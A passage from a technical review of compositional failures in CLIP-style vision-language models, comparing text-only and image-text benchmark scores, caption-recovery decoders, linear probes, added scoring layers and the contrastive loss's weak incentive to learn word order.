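| GPT-5 descriptions, searched with Meta CLIP 2 | 0.266 | 0.174 | 0.7 |

Meta CLIP 2 is a general model, while the two MMRet systems were trained specifically on searches that combine a picture with an instruction. In the GPT-5 system, the language model first describes the picture the user wants, then Meta CLIP 2 uses that description to search.

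Mahadev and colleagues conclude that the more accurate systems are more sensitive to phrasing and may have overfitted to particular wordings. The accuracy of these systems does tend to vary more in absolute terms, but a system that finds almost nothing under any phrasing has little accuracy to lose, so its range is narrow. Relative to its accuracy, Meta CLIP 2 varies more than three times as much as the best MMRet system.

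Meta CLIP 2 with the picture alone never uses the instruction, so its range under rewording should be zero, but it is 0.037. That range must therefore include some variation unrelated to wording, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from.

In a further experiment, a larger vision-language model judged whether each retrieved picture was relevant. Reordering the results by these judgements roughly doubled the accuracy of Meta CLIP 2 with picture and text, from 0.044 to 0.087, and widened its range from 0.114 to 0.149. The system therefore looks less consistent on the paper's own measure, but it became more consistent relative to its accuracy, as the ratio of range to accuracy fell from 2.6 to 1.7.

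*Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) avoids the problem of averaging over many relevant pictures by tracking a single one. It searches with several captions of that picture and records the picture's rank each time. If the picture ranks 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 5th and 40th for five captions, the gap between best and worst is 39 places. A model trained with the paper's own method had smaller gaps than one trained in the usual CLIP way. But different people's captions of one picture often mention different things, so some of the gap reflects content rather than wording. The picture should rank lower for a caption that mentions only a dog than for one that also mentions the red car behind it.

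## Is the meaning missing from the vector, or does the similarity score fail to read it?

A text encoder can fail a test because its vector lacks the information that distinguishes a true caption from a look-alike, or because the vector contains that information in a form that barely affects cosine similarity. The first problem would call for a better encoder, while the second might need only a better way of comparing vectors.

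Cosine similarity can fail to reflect information that the vectors contain. Suppose a caption's vector has three numbers, which represent the things the caption mentions, its wording, and how those things are related. The original caption is (1, 0, 0.1), the paraphrase is (1, 0.4, 0.1) and the look-alike is (1, 0, −0.1). The sign of the last number separates the look-alike from the two true captions, but that number is so small that the paraphrase's different wording lowers its cosine with the original more than the look-alike's different meaning does.

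| Pair | Cosine | Cosine after multiplying the last number by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrase and look-alike | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Original and look-alike | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The item fails the text-only test because the original is closer to the look-alike (0.98) than to the paraphrase (0.93). Multiplying the last number in each vector by 5 makes the item pass without adding any information.

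Comparing the captions with a picture can also reveal the difference. If the picture's vector is (1, 0, 1), its cosine similarity is 0.77 with the original, 0.72 with the paraphrase and 0.63 with the look-alike. The unstretched captions therefore pass the image-text test even though they fail the text-only test.

### Scores with and without the picture

Dumpala and colleagues concluded that text encoders are the main bottleneck on SugarCrepe++ because they found that all the models do significantly better with the picture. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 45.2% on swapped objects with the picture and 19.7% from the captions alone. The table gives image-text scores, with the lead over the text-only score in brackets.

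| Image-text score (%) | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced objects | Replaced attributes | Replaced relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.2 (+25.4) | 45.2 (+12.2) | 86.8 (+3.1) | 65.6 (+6.5) | 56.3 (+17.6) |
| LAION CLIP (RoBERTa) | 44.3 (+14.9) | 56.3 (+3.7) | 89.0 (−5.5) | 74.5 (−6.0) | 59.4 (+1.6) |
| FLAVA | 54.4 (+9.2) | 59.2 (+1.4) | 89.6 (−4.8) | 73.4 (+0.9) | 60.1 (+2.1) |
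| BLIP | 47.4 (+16.2) | 60.6 (+7.6) | 92.6 (+3.6) | 72.1 (−3.1) | 56.8 (−0.7) |
| SegCLIP | 45.6 (+20.2) | 46.1 (+5.5) | 85.9 (−9.3) | 62.7 (−5.2) | 54.8 (+12.9) |
| ALBEF | 28.9 (+18.9) | 36.8 (+18.0) | 76.3 (+20.7) | 56.4 (+26.0) | 47.8 (+17.2) |

The statement is true of swaps, where all 12 models with both scores do better with the picture, but not of replacements, where seven of the 12 do better without it on at least one kind. LAION CLIP, for example, scores 94.6% on replaced objects from the captions alone and 89.0% with the picture. On replaced attributes, it scores 80.5% from the captions alone and 74.5% with the picture. The picture side seems to be the weaker one on these items. The captions alone show that one of them lists squash instead of potatoes, but with the picture the image encoder also has to recognise what is in the pan.

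Even a large lead doesn't show that the caption vectors lack information. Both tests use the same three caption vectors, so a model can pass the image-text test only if those vectors differ in a useful way. CLIP's 45.2% therefore suggests that the vectors contain more about who is where than the cosines between them show. But some of that score may come from implausible look-alikes, since larger models given only random noise averaged 41% to 45% on the whole benchmark.

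If the text encoder were the only bottleneck, a better one should raise both the text-only score and the score with the picture. CLIP-SVLC, a retrained version of CLIP, raises the text-only score on replaced relations from 38.6% to 51.3%, but its score with the picture drops from 56.3% to 47.3%.

VISLA gives a less precise comparison. Dumpala and colleagues found that CLIP, when given the picture, ranked one true caption above the look-alike 68.9% of the time and the other 67.6% of the time. It therefore ranked both above the look-alike between 36.5% and 67.6% of the time, compared with its text-only score of 34.6%.

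### Rebuilding captions from their vectors

Trying to recover a caption from its vector is a more direct way to find out what the vector contains. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a decoder, a model that writes text, to do this. They reasoned that if a strong, well-trained decoder can't recover a detail, a vision-language model probably can't use it either.

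They froze each text encoder and trained a separate decoder for it. Each decoder was T5-large, a pretrained language model, which received the encoder's vectors through a linear map and learned to write out the original captions. They trained on about three million web captions.

Kamath and colleagues then tested the decoders on CompPrompts, a set of 18,100 new captions that describe anything from a single animal or person to two of them with properties and relations. They paired the nouns at random, which gave captions such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that a decoder couldn't guess a caption from what usually happens. A caption counted as recovered only if every word matched.

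| Recovered exactly (%), by kind of caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 3.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| "a cat that is not orange" | 18.0 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
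| "two cats" | 0.3 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, leaving out numbers and negation | 13.2 | 28.5 | 41.6 |

To check that the task was possible, Kamath and colleagues trained another T5 model to compress each caption into a single vector from which it could be rebuilt. A decoder recovered 92.9% of the captions from those vectors, so one vector can hold nearly everything in these sentences.

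The low scores partly reflect the decoder's errors. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 3.0% on captions like "a cat", but its vector surely encodes the animal. The decoder tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", perhaps because web captions are rarely that short. It also wrote "three of shrimp" for "three shrimps".

Another problem with exact matching is that it rewards encoders for keeping a sentence's form as well as its meaning. "A cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat" mean the same thing, so an encoder that represented only meaning would give them the same vector. That vector would not indicate which sentence the decoder should write, so the decoder would get at least one of them wrong.

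Kamath and colleagues also counted how often the decoder recovered all the right words but put them in the wrong order. These errors are more informative because harmless additions don't affect them. In captions where each property has to go with the right thing, when the decoder recovered all the right words, it put them in the wrong order 51.8% of the time for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 55.5% for ViT-L/14. That is about what chance would give if each caption has two plausible arrangements. The sentence encoder was not much better, at 44.2%.

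The decoder may cause some of these errors. Kamath and colleagues note that T5 might write "a dog chasing a cat" because its training made that phrase more likely than "a cat chasing a dog". They used only one kind of decoder, so they couldn't tell which errors came from the decoder and which came from information missing from the vectors.

### Does recovery predict matching?

To link recovery to image matching, the same team wrote captions for 600 pairs of COCO photographs. The captions in each pair differ by one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". As in Winoground's caption test, a model gets a pair right only if it chooses the correct caption for both photographs, so random guessing scores 25%. The recovery scores come from similar captions in CompPrompts.

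| What changes | CLIP ViT-L/14: recovered (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14: passed (%) | RoBERTa version: recovered (%) | RoBERTa version: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, one thing | 28.5 | 15 | 92.3 | 10 |
| Left or right, two things | 4.4 | 8 | 28.3 | 20 |
| Before or after | 26.8 | 30 | 18.5 | 23 |
| Verb, one thing | 71.6 | 89 | 30.0 | 91 |
| Verb, two things | 37.2 | 63 | 48.8 | 65 |
| Adjective | 81.8 | 85 | 17.0 | 87 |

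For CLIP ViT-L/14, the captions that the decoder recovers well are mostly the ones the model matches well, which is the best evidence for a bottleneck in the text encoder. But the version of CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder doesn't follow this pattern. Its decoder recovers only 17% of the captions with an adjective, yet the model passes 87% of the pairs with such captions. For captions like "a cat on the left", the decoder recovers 92.3%, but the model passes only 10% of the pairs.

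Exact matching probably explains the adjective results, because the vector can contain the colour of a fire hydrant even if the decoder adds a street to the sentence. It can't explain the results for left and right, where the word is nearly always recoverable and the model still does worse than guessing. That failure must come from the image encoder or from how the cosine compares the two vectors.

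Kamath and colleagues also compared recovery and matching on the same captions, this time judging the rebuilt captions by hand and ignoring small slips. When the decoder got at least one caption of a pair wrong, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed to choose both captions correctly 83% of the time. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed 47% of the time. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary but not sufficient for good matching. The 17% pass rate after failed recovery is no better than guessing, which is consistent with recovery being necessary but doesn't prove it, because captions about left and right could be hard for the decoder and the image encoder for unrelated reasons.

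### Captions that training never compares

CLIP's loss never compares captions with one another, so Mistretta and colleagues expect the similarities between captions to be unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. They tested this on three datasets with several captions per picture, using each picture's first caption as a search query. A good encoder would rank the picture's other captions at the top.

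Mistretta and colleagues then ran the same searches but replaced the query caption's vector with an output from the image encoder. This encoder normally receives a picture cut into patches. They instead gave it one to four artificial patches and adjusted these over 1,000 steps to bring the encoder's output as close as possible to the caption's vector. Comparing this output with ordinary caption vectors turns a text-to-text comparison into an image-to-text one, the kind CLIP was trained on.

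The stand-in did better in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Average search quality, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 37.7 to 40.6 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 40.8 to 44.4 for SigLIP. On nine collections of ordinary text, such as film reviews and scientific abstracts, CLIP's average rose from 27.0 to 34.0. Converting vectors does not by itself improve results. Mistretta and colleagues converted image vectors to text vectors before sorting the images into categories, so that CLIP compared text with text instead of images with text. Its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%.

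The conversion uses only the caption's vector, so the gains imply that the vector contains information that its cosine similarities with other captions don't reflect. But the gains on captions are small, and finding the right topic is mostly enough to do well on the task. Different captions of one picture are rarely paraphrases, and the collections contain no captions deliberately written to look alike but differ in meaning. The results therefore don't show that converting the query would help an encoder tell "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog".

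Herzog and Wang dispute the explanation, though they tested it only on images. Mistretta and colleagues had shown that CLIP sometimes ranks pictures of cats above pictures of dogs when the query is a dog. Herzog and Wang repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained only on images. CLIP scored 87.1 and the two DINO models scored 81.8 and 84.3, so CLIP's lack of an image-to-image loss can't be the cause of the errors. They suggest that pictures of a dog and a cat can be alike in other ways, such as the setting, and that the conversion helps because it reduces a picture to its main subject.

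The same objection probably applies to text. BGE-base, a sentence encoder that did train on comparing texts, passes only 17.1% of the swapped-object items in SugarCrepe++, fewer than CLIP does.

Another result suggests that the missing text-to-text loss isn't the whole explanation. SLIP is a version of CLIP with an added loss that compares pictures with pictures but not captions with captions. Converting the query raised the caption search score of the smaller SLIP model only from 45.8 to 46.4, while it raised the score of CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same captions from 51.4 to 54.5. The average image vector and the average text vector are also closer together in SLIP (0.57 apart) than in CLIP (0.82 apart), so the size of the gain may depend on how far apart the two encoders place their vectors.

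### Which colour goes with which shape

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether the vectors encode which property belongs to which object. Their captions follow a fixed pattern, such as "blue cylinder and red cube". For each object, they trained a probe, a single linear map, to predict the object's colour. They tested the probes on combinations left out of training, so a probe might be trained on "brown cube and blue sphere" and tested on "brown cube and red cylinder".

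With CLIP's text vectors, the probes' accuracy at identifying the right colour was 98% to 100%, depending on the model and the set of captions, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 80% for captions with up to ten objects.

As a control, the team trained a new encoder to recognise which colours a caption mentions without linking them to objects, and its vectors allowed 85% accuracy on text. They take the gap between this and CLIP's score as evidence that a bag of words can't support such links. But 85% is too high for a true bag of words, which would give "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" the same vector. A probe could then only choose between the two colours. The colours are the same in one item in eight, so its best accuracy would be about 56%:

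$$\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac78 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5625$$

The control's vectors must therefore have kept traces of word order, although nothing in its training required this. High accuracy on captions with a fixed pattern is weak evidence that CLIP learned to represent who has which property. Some of that accuracy may arise only because reordering a neural network's input usually changes its output a little.

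The team then tried to make the cosine use this information. They kept both encoders frozen and added one matrix A, applied to the caption's vector v before its comparison with the picture's vector u:

$$\text{score} = u \cdot (A v)$$

A starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training can then make it stretch some directions and shrink others, much like multiplying the last number by 5 in the invented example. Training used CLIP's usual loss, with captions that attach colours to the wrong objects as extra wrong answers. For ViT-B/32, A has 262,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in CLIP itself.

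| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | CLIP with the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, two captions | 58 | 95 |
| Coloured animals, two captions | 50 | 94 |
| ARO, swapped attributes | 63 | 69 |
| ARO, swapped nouns around a relation | 63 | 82 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62 | 74 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 80 | 82 |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 56 | 46 |

The first two rows use ViT-L/14 with a layer trained on the same kind of synthetic picture, and the others use ViT-B/32 with a layer trained on COCO. The synthetic results show that the caption and picture vectors both encode which colour belongs to which object, but plain cosine similarity misses this information. Because the layer works on finished vectors, anyone with a stored collection of them could use it without running the encoders again, though it makes ordinary classification worse.

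The gains on real captions are harder to interpret. For COCO, the team made wrong captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives, producing sentences such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". When they trained the layer without these captions, its accuracy on ARO's relations was 59%, below plain CLIP's. The layer may therefore have learned partly to reject garbled sentences, which also helps on ARO.

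The layer also has trouble with new combinations. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on a collection in which some colour-shape pairs, such as a brown cube, appear only in the test, its accuracy was 1.29%. On their own version, where every pair appears somewhere in training, its accuracy was 94.3%. The layer seems to learn particular pairs rather than a general rule for attaching colours to objects.

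Training the layer on colours and objects didn't improve its handling of position either. Accuracy stayed at 31% on What'sUp, which tests words such as "left" and "under". It rose to 54% after training on half of that benchmark, so the vectors contain some information about position.

The layer also pushed the vectors of original and shuffled captions further apart, which should make one half of the text-only comparison easier. Koishigarina and colleagues didn't measure whether it pushed paraphrases apart too. If it did, the text-only score might not improve.

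### Matching phrases with parts of the picture

Another way to leave the encoders alone is to compare smaller pieces. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, blame the single cosine between a whole picture and a whole caption. Their method works in four steps:

1. Cut the picture into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases, so that "a black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
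3. Encode every crop and phrase with the frozen encoders, and find the crop that best matches each phrase.
4. Average those best matches to get the score.

They tested it on BiSCoR-Ctrl, which has 4,000 items made from computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. Each item has two pictures and two captions that swap a colour, material, size or number. To pass, a model has to choose the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. This means the two correct pairs must have the two highest cosines of the four, which would happen one time in six (16.7%) by guessing.

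| Passed (%) | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one cosine | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, phrases and crops | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| SigLIP 2 giant, one cosine | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| SigLIP 2 giant, phrases and crops | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 56.4 |

Colour improves greatly, while size and quantity stay near or below chance. A crop can show that a cube is red, but whether it is the large one depends on the other objects, and quantity requires counting.

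We can conclude little from these results about the vector of a whole caption, because the program that splits the caption decides which colour goes with which object. The text encoder only has to represent "black cat" correctly. The method would also add no information for many captions with swapped objects. "A close up of a dog with a car in the back" and its swapped version contain the same dog and the same car, so only the full captions differ. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, found that the image crops were essential to the gain, which suggests that much of the problem lies on the image side.

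Miranda and colleagues then replaced the hand-made rules with a small transformer (the type of network CLIP uses), trained to predict whether a picture and caption match. One version took as input the frozen encoders' states for every patch of the picture and every token of the caption. Another had the same design but took only the two final vectors. The table shows the results after training on COCO, for CLIP and for Perception Encoder, a newer model from Meta.

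| Score (%) | CLIP: SugarCrepe swaps | CLIP: BiSCoR-Ctrl | Perception Encoder: SugarCrepe swaps | Perception Encoder: BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 63.3 | 1.4 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Retraining both encoders | 68.9 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 8.3 |
| Added network, final vectors only | 63.5 | 1.2 | 68.0 | 1.9 |
| Added network, patches and tokens | 76.3 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 30.0 |

The network that read only the final vectors did no better than the plain cosine, and for Perception Encoder it did worse. The network that read patches and tokens did better on every test, although CLIP's 15.1% is slightly below chance. So the details are easier to use before the encoders reduce their states to single vectors. The experiment changes the picture and the caption together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss happens on the text side.

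The main difference between this experiment and the one with the added matrix, which brought CLIP to 95% on similar coloured shapes using only the final vectors, is the training data. This may explain why their results seem to conflict. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on the same kind of drawn scenes as they tested it on, while Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on drawings. The final vectors contain information about colours and shapes, but a method that learns to read it from one kind of scene may not be able to read it from another. The 1.29% result on new colour-shape pairs also suggests this.

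### What a successful readout can prove

If a probe recovers a fact from a caption's vector, captions that differ in that fact must have different vectors. This rules out a strict bag of words. The probe's success doesn't show that the encoder represents the fact in a general way or that anything in CLIP uses it.

If every sentence were assigned a random vector, a decoder with the complete list of sentences and their vectors could recover each caption perfectly, including who does what to whom. Yet the vector for "the cat is under the table" would be no closer to the one for "the table is above the cat" than to the one for a sentence about tractors. The T5 model from which a decoder recovered 92.9% of captions has a milder form of this problem, because its training rewarded it for keeping the words.

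Understanding a paraphrase also requires the opposite skill, ignoring differences in form that don't affect meaning. These decoder and probe experiments measured whether different captions get distinguishable vectors, but not whether equivalent captions get similar ones. A better experiment would train a probe on active sentences, such as "a horse pulls a trolley", and test it on passive ones, such as "a trolley is pulled by a horse". If the probe still identified the horse as the one pulling, the vector would represent that role independently of word order, but if it chose the trolley, it would have learned to pick the first noun.

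The answer therefore depends on the kind of meaning. The vector often links colours to the right objects, but the cosine gives those links too little weight. The words "left" and "right" can be recovered less reliably from CLIP's own vectors, and matching is poor even when they can be recovered. For numbers above one, the decoders recovered almost nothing, though exact-match scoring somewhat understates what they recovered.

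## Does training on images and captions cause the confusion?

Training on images and captions seems to cause part of the confusion. Encoders trained on text alone are much better at detecting a changed relation, but many of them fail on swapped objects about as often as CLIP does.

### Encoders that never saw a picture

Sentence encoders are a useful control because, like CLIP's text encoder, they turn a sentence into one vector for comparison by cosine similarity, but they learn to do this mostly from pairs of related sentences. Dumpala and colleagues ran 17 of them on VISLA and 16 on SugarCrepe++. The smallest has about 23 million parameters, and the largest are built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. The table compares some of their text-only scores with those of CLIP ViT-B/32 and the LAION version of CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder.

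| Text-only score (%) | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced objects | Replaced attributes | Replaced relations | VISLA general | VISLA spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-MiniLM-L6 | 14.3 | 22.5 | 93.9 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 43.8 |
| BGE-small | 15.5 | 24.0 | 94.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 48.0 |
| All-RoBERTa-large | 42.0 | 45.2 | 94.6 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 47.0 |
| Sentence-T5-xl | 47.3 | 49.2 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 51.1 |
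| E5-Mistral | 33.5 | 37.8 | 96.7 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 52.5 |
| Angle-Llama | 38.0 | 45.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 52.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19.7 | 33.0 | 83.7 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| LAION CLIP (RoBERTa) | 29.4 | 52.7 | 94.6 | 80.5 | 57.8 | 53.3 | 36.3 |

On replaced relations in Dumpala and colleagues' tests, the weakest sentence encoder scores 63.9%, while the best vision-language encoder without extra training scores 60.7%. Captions about position show a similar gap. The sentence encoders score 44% to 53% on VISLA's spatial items, and the best of the 12 main vision-language models scores 40.6%.

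Sentence encoders also fail on swaps. Eleven of the 16 score below a third on swapped objects, ten of them by more than two standard errors. On swapped attributes, no sentence encoder reaches 50%, while LAION CLIP scores 52.7% and FLAVA 57.8%. So learning from pictures doesn't explain the failures on swaps, and it may help with attributes. Two pictures in a training batch can easily differ in whether the cat is yellow or green, so CLIP's training gives some reward for keeping adjectives with their nouns.

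Larger sentence encoders tend to do better on swaps, but the best score on swapped objects, 47.3%, is only half the human score. Instructions don't help much either. Instructor-large accepts a written instruction along with each sentence. When Dumpala and colleagues used an instruction to represent spatial meaning, the model's score rose from 73.8% to 77.8% on replaced relations but fell from 26.5% to 22.9% on swapped objects.

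Text encoders trained without images also do poorly on spatial position. In the VISLA comparison that starts from whichever true caption is worded less like the look-alike, CLIP passes 52.7% of the spatial items. The 17 sentence encoders, including the two with 7 billion parameters, pass between 53% and 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The control isn't perfect, because the groups differ in more than whether they trained on images. Sentence encoders train by comparing texts with other texts, which CLIP's loss never does. Some also train on examples very similar to those in the test. Angle-Llama, which has the best score on replaced relations, trained on natural-language inference data, in which people mark whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

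LaBSE is the one sentence encoder that scores far below the others on VISLA's general items. It passes 33.9% of them, about the same as CLIP, and like CLIP it does much better on the easier comparison (84.9%) than on the harder one (35.1%). Google trained LaBSE mainly to match sentences with their translations, much as CLIP is trained to match text with pictures. Pictures can't have caused LaBSE's low scores, but a lack of direct comparison between sentences in one language could have. LaBSE is only one model, though, and on the spatial items it scores 44.5%, like the other sentence encoders.

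Two studies from 2023 compared the groups on other tasks. *Is BERT Blind?*, by Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, found that CLIP's text encoder beat text-only models on tasks that need implicit visual reasoning. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* found that text-only models were better at general language understanding. Both findings can be true, although Dumpala and colleagues, who summarise them, call them ambiguous. A text encoder that learns from pictures may pick up what things look like and learn less about the rest of the language.

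### Why the loss gives little reason to learn word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to the training task. Most of the wrong captions in a training batch describe something other than what the image shows. If only one caption mentions a horse and grass, the model can match it to the image by those words alone and ignore their order.

CLIP's loss shows how little the shortcut costs. Suppose a text encoder ignored word order but was otherwise perfect. It would go wrong only when a batch contained two captions with the same words and different meanings, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions would have the same vector, so neither could get more than half of the total share in its picture's row. The same limit applies on average in the two columns. In a batch of N pairs, the loss would rise by at least

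$$\frac{4\log 2}{2N}$$

which is about 0.00004 for the 32,768 pairs that OpenAI used. Most batches probably contain no such pair, and then the cost is zero.

Chen and colleagues formalise this argument by proving that an encoder that ignores word swaps can still satisfy CLIP's objective. Their proof covers an idealised form of the loss and shows only that the loss permits such an encoder, not that training produces one.

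The same calculation suggests a reason why paraphrases end up apart, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a batch has photographs of two different dogs, captioned "a dog on the beach" and "a dog at the seaside". An encoder that captured only the meaning would give both captions nearly the same vector and incur the same penalty as before. An encoder that also kept traces of the wording could avoid some of the penalty if the wording carried some information about the picture. A batch probably contains two captions with nearly the same meaning far more often than two captions with swapped words. If so, CLIP's loss pushes paraphrases apart more often than look-alikes.

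Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the shortcut by shuffling the words of every caption in a COCO search test with 5,000 pictures. The table shows how often each model still ranked a correct caption first for a picture.

| Correct caption ranked first (%) | CLIP | X-VLM | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 50.3 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| All other words shuffled | 41.5 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
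| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 63.3 | 69.0 |

They describe the losses as marginal for most models, which understates the loss for CLIP. Its accuracy falls by about a third when all the words are shuffled. The remaining 34.1% is still far above chance, since a random guess would almost never pick the right caption from so many. Most of the test can therefore be passed without word order.

The loss in accuracy may also overstate how much CLIP gets from word order, because the model saw few scrambled captions in training and may handle them badly for that reason alone. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives attaches properties to the wrong things, while shuffling the other words mostly garbles the grammar. If CLIP relied on which thing has which property, shuffling the nouns and adjectives should lower its accuracy more, but both shuffles lower it by about the same amount.

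Shuffling the pictures matters about as little in this kind of test as shuffling the words. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues cut each picture into four horizontal strips and rearranged them, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first 40.2% of the time, even though an object that had been above another could now be below it. With nine rearranged squares, the figure was 28.4%.

### Training on bags of words

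If the loss gives little reason to learn word order, removing word order from the training captions should do little harm. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A Fistful of Words*, training CLIP-style models on 2.9 million captioned web pictures and then testing how well they classified ImageNet photographs.

In their main experiment they left 10% of the captions intact and reduced the rest in five steps:

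1. Shuffle the words.
2. Remove numbers, punctuation and small words such as "the" and "were".
3. Remove any word that never appears in the intact captions.
4. Remove the 1,000 words that are most frequent in the intact captions.
5. Keep at most four of the remaining words.

The average caption shrank from 10.3 words to 3.2, and about a fifth of the pictures dropped out because their captions had no words left. The table gives results for one text encoder, DistilBERT.

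| Training captions | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All intact | 29.5 |
| All shuffled | 26.9 |
| All shuffled, small words removed | 28.5 |
| 90% shuffled, small words removed | 28.9 |
| 90% reduced by all five steps | 30.1 |

The model trained mostly on bags of words did slightly better than the one trained on sentences. Word order still helped a little, since shuffling every caption lowered performance by 2.6 points. But also removing the small words recovered most of that loss, probably because they are only noise when out of order.

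Tejankar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of frequent words. When those words are present, a model can match many pictures using only common words and learn little about rare ones. Removing the common words raised the training loss and improved accuracy, whereas the other deformations raised the loss without improving accuracy. This suggests that, besides ignoring word order, CLIP can take the shortcut of relying on the most common words during training.

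ImageNet is an easy test for a model trained on bags of words because its categories are names of things. Finding captions for COCO pictures is harder, and the model trained on sentences ranked a correct caption first for 23.0% of the pictures, against 17.7% for the other model. But the reduced captions had lost both their word order and two thirds of their words, including common nouns that COCO captions often use, so the gap could come from either loss. After both models were trained further on intact COCO captions, the scores were closer, at 55.8% against 54.4%.

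The experiment provides limited evidence about CLIP for two reasons. The text encoders were trained on ordinary text before they were trained on captions, so even the bag-of-words models started with some information about word order. The experiment also didn't compare captions with each other, so we don't know whether training on intact sentences would have given a better text-only score.

### What more data and different designs change

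CLIP variants trained on more data tend to score higher on the text-only test, as with the two versions of X-VLM. The numbers of training pairs in the table come from Dumpala and colleagues.

| Text-only score (%) | Training pairs | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 19.7 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 17.1 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
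| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 26.8 | 39.1 | 49.8 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 27.6 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 with RoBERTa | 2 billion | 29.4 | 52.7 | 57.8 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 with multilingual RoBERTa | 5 billion | 30.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Models trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs score 13 to 19 points higher on replaced relations, and about 8 to 10 points higher on swapped objects, than models trained on 400 million. Models trained on 5 billion pairs score almost the same as those trained on 2 billion, but much of the added data is in languages other than English, so this comparison may not show the effect of more English captions.

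The two ViT-L/14 models are a closer match because they have the same design and number of parameters. The DataComp model scores about 10 points higher in all three columns. Its 13 billion training pairs probably include repeats, because the DataComp collection has about 1.4 billion. OpenAI went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, which also comes to about 13 billion examples, so the gain must come from something else about the data, such as more variety or better filtering.

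The effect of the text encoder's design is harder to separate from that of the data. LAION trained its ViT-H/14 and RoBERTa models on the same 2 billion pairs. The RoBERTa model is much smaller (212 million parameters against 986 million) but scores 6 points higher on replaced relations. That gap is smaller than the 13 points between ViT-H/14 and CLIP ViT-B/32, which suggests that RoBERTa accounts for the smaller part of LAION CLIP's lead.

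AltCLIP provides better evidence that the text encoder matters. Its makers replaced a CLIP model's text encoder with one that had already learned from text in many languages, then trained the replacement to reproduce the original's vectors. AltCLIP scores 56.7% on replaced relations, while none of OpenAI's CLIP models reaches 40%. The new encoder presumably does better because it kept some of what it had learned from text. On swapped objects, AltCLIP scores 25.4%, which is still below chance.

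Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest something similar about image generators, though only as speculation. They note that Imagen, a Google generator that uses the language model T5 as its text encoder, follows descriptions of several objects better than generators that use CLIP's text encoder. Those generators differ in many other ways. But Sentence-T5-xl, also built on T5, has the best scores on swaps among the sentence encoders.

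Dumpala and colleagues also conclude that a contrastive loss alone may not be enough, because FLAVA and BLIP, which have additional training objectives, score higher than most purely contrastive models. FLAVA is the stronger example because it matches LAION CLIP on replaced relations with 70 million training pairs instead of 2 billion. ALBEF and BLIP-2 fit the conclusion less well. ALBEF has three objectives but is among the lowest scorers. BLIP-2 has the same three objectives and number of training pairs as BLIP, but scores 43.5% on replaced relations against BLIP's 57.5%.

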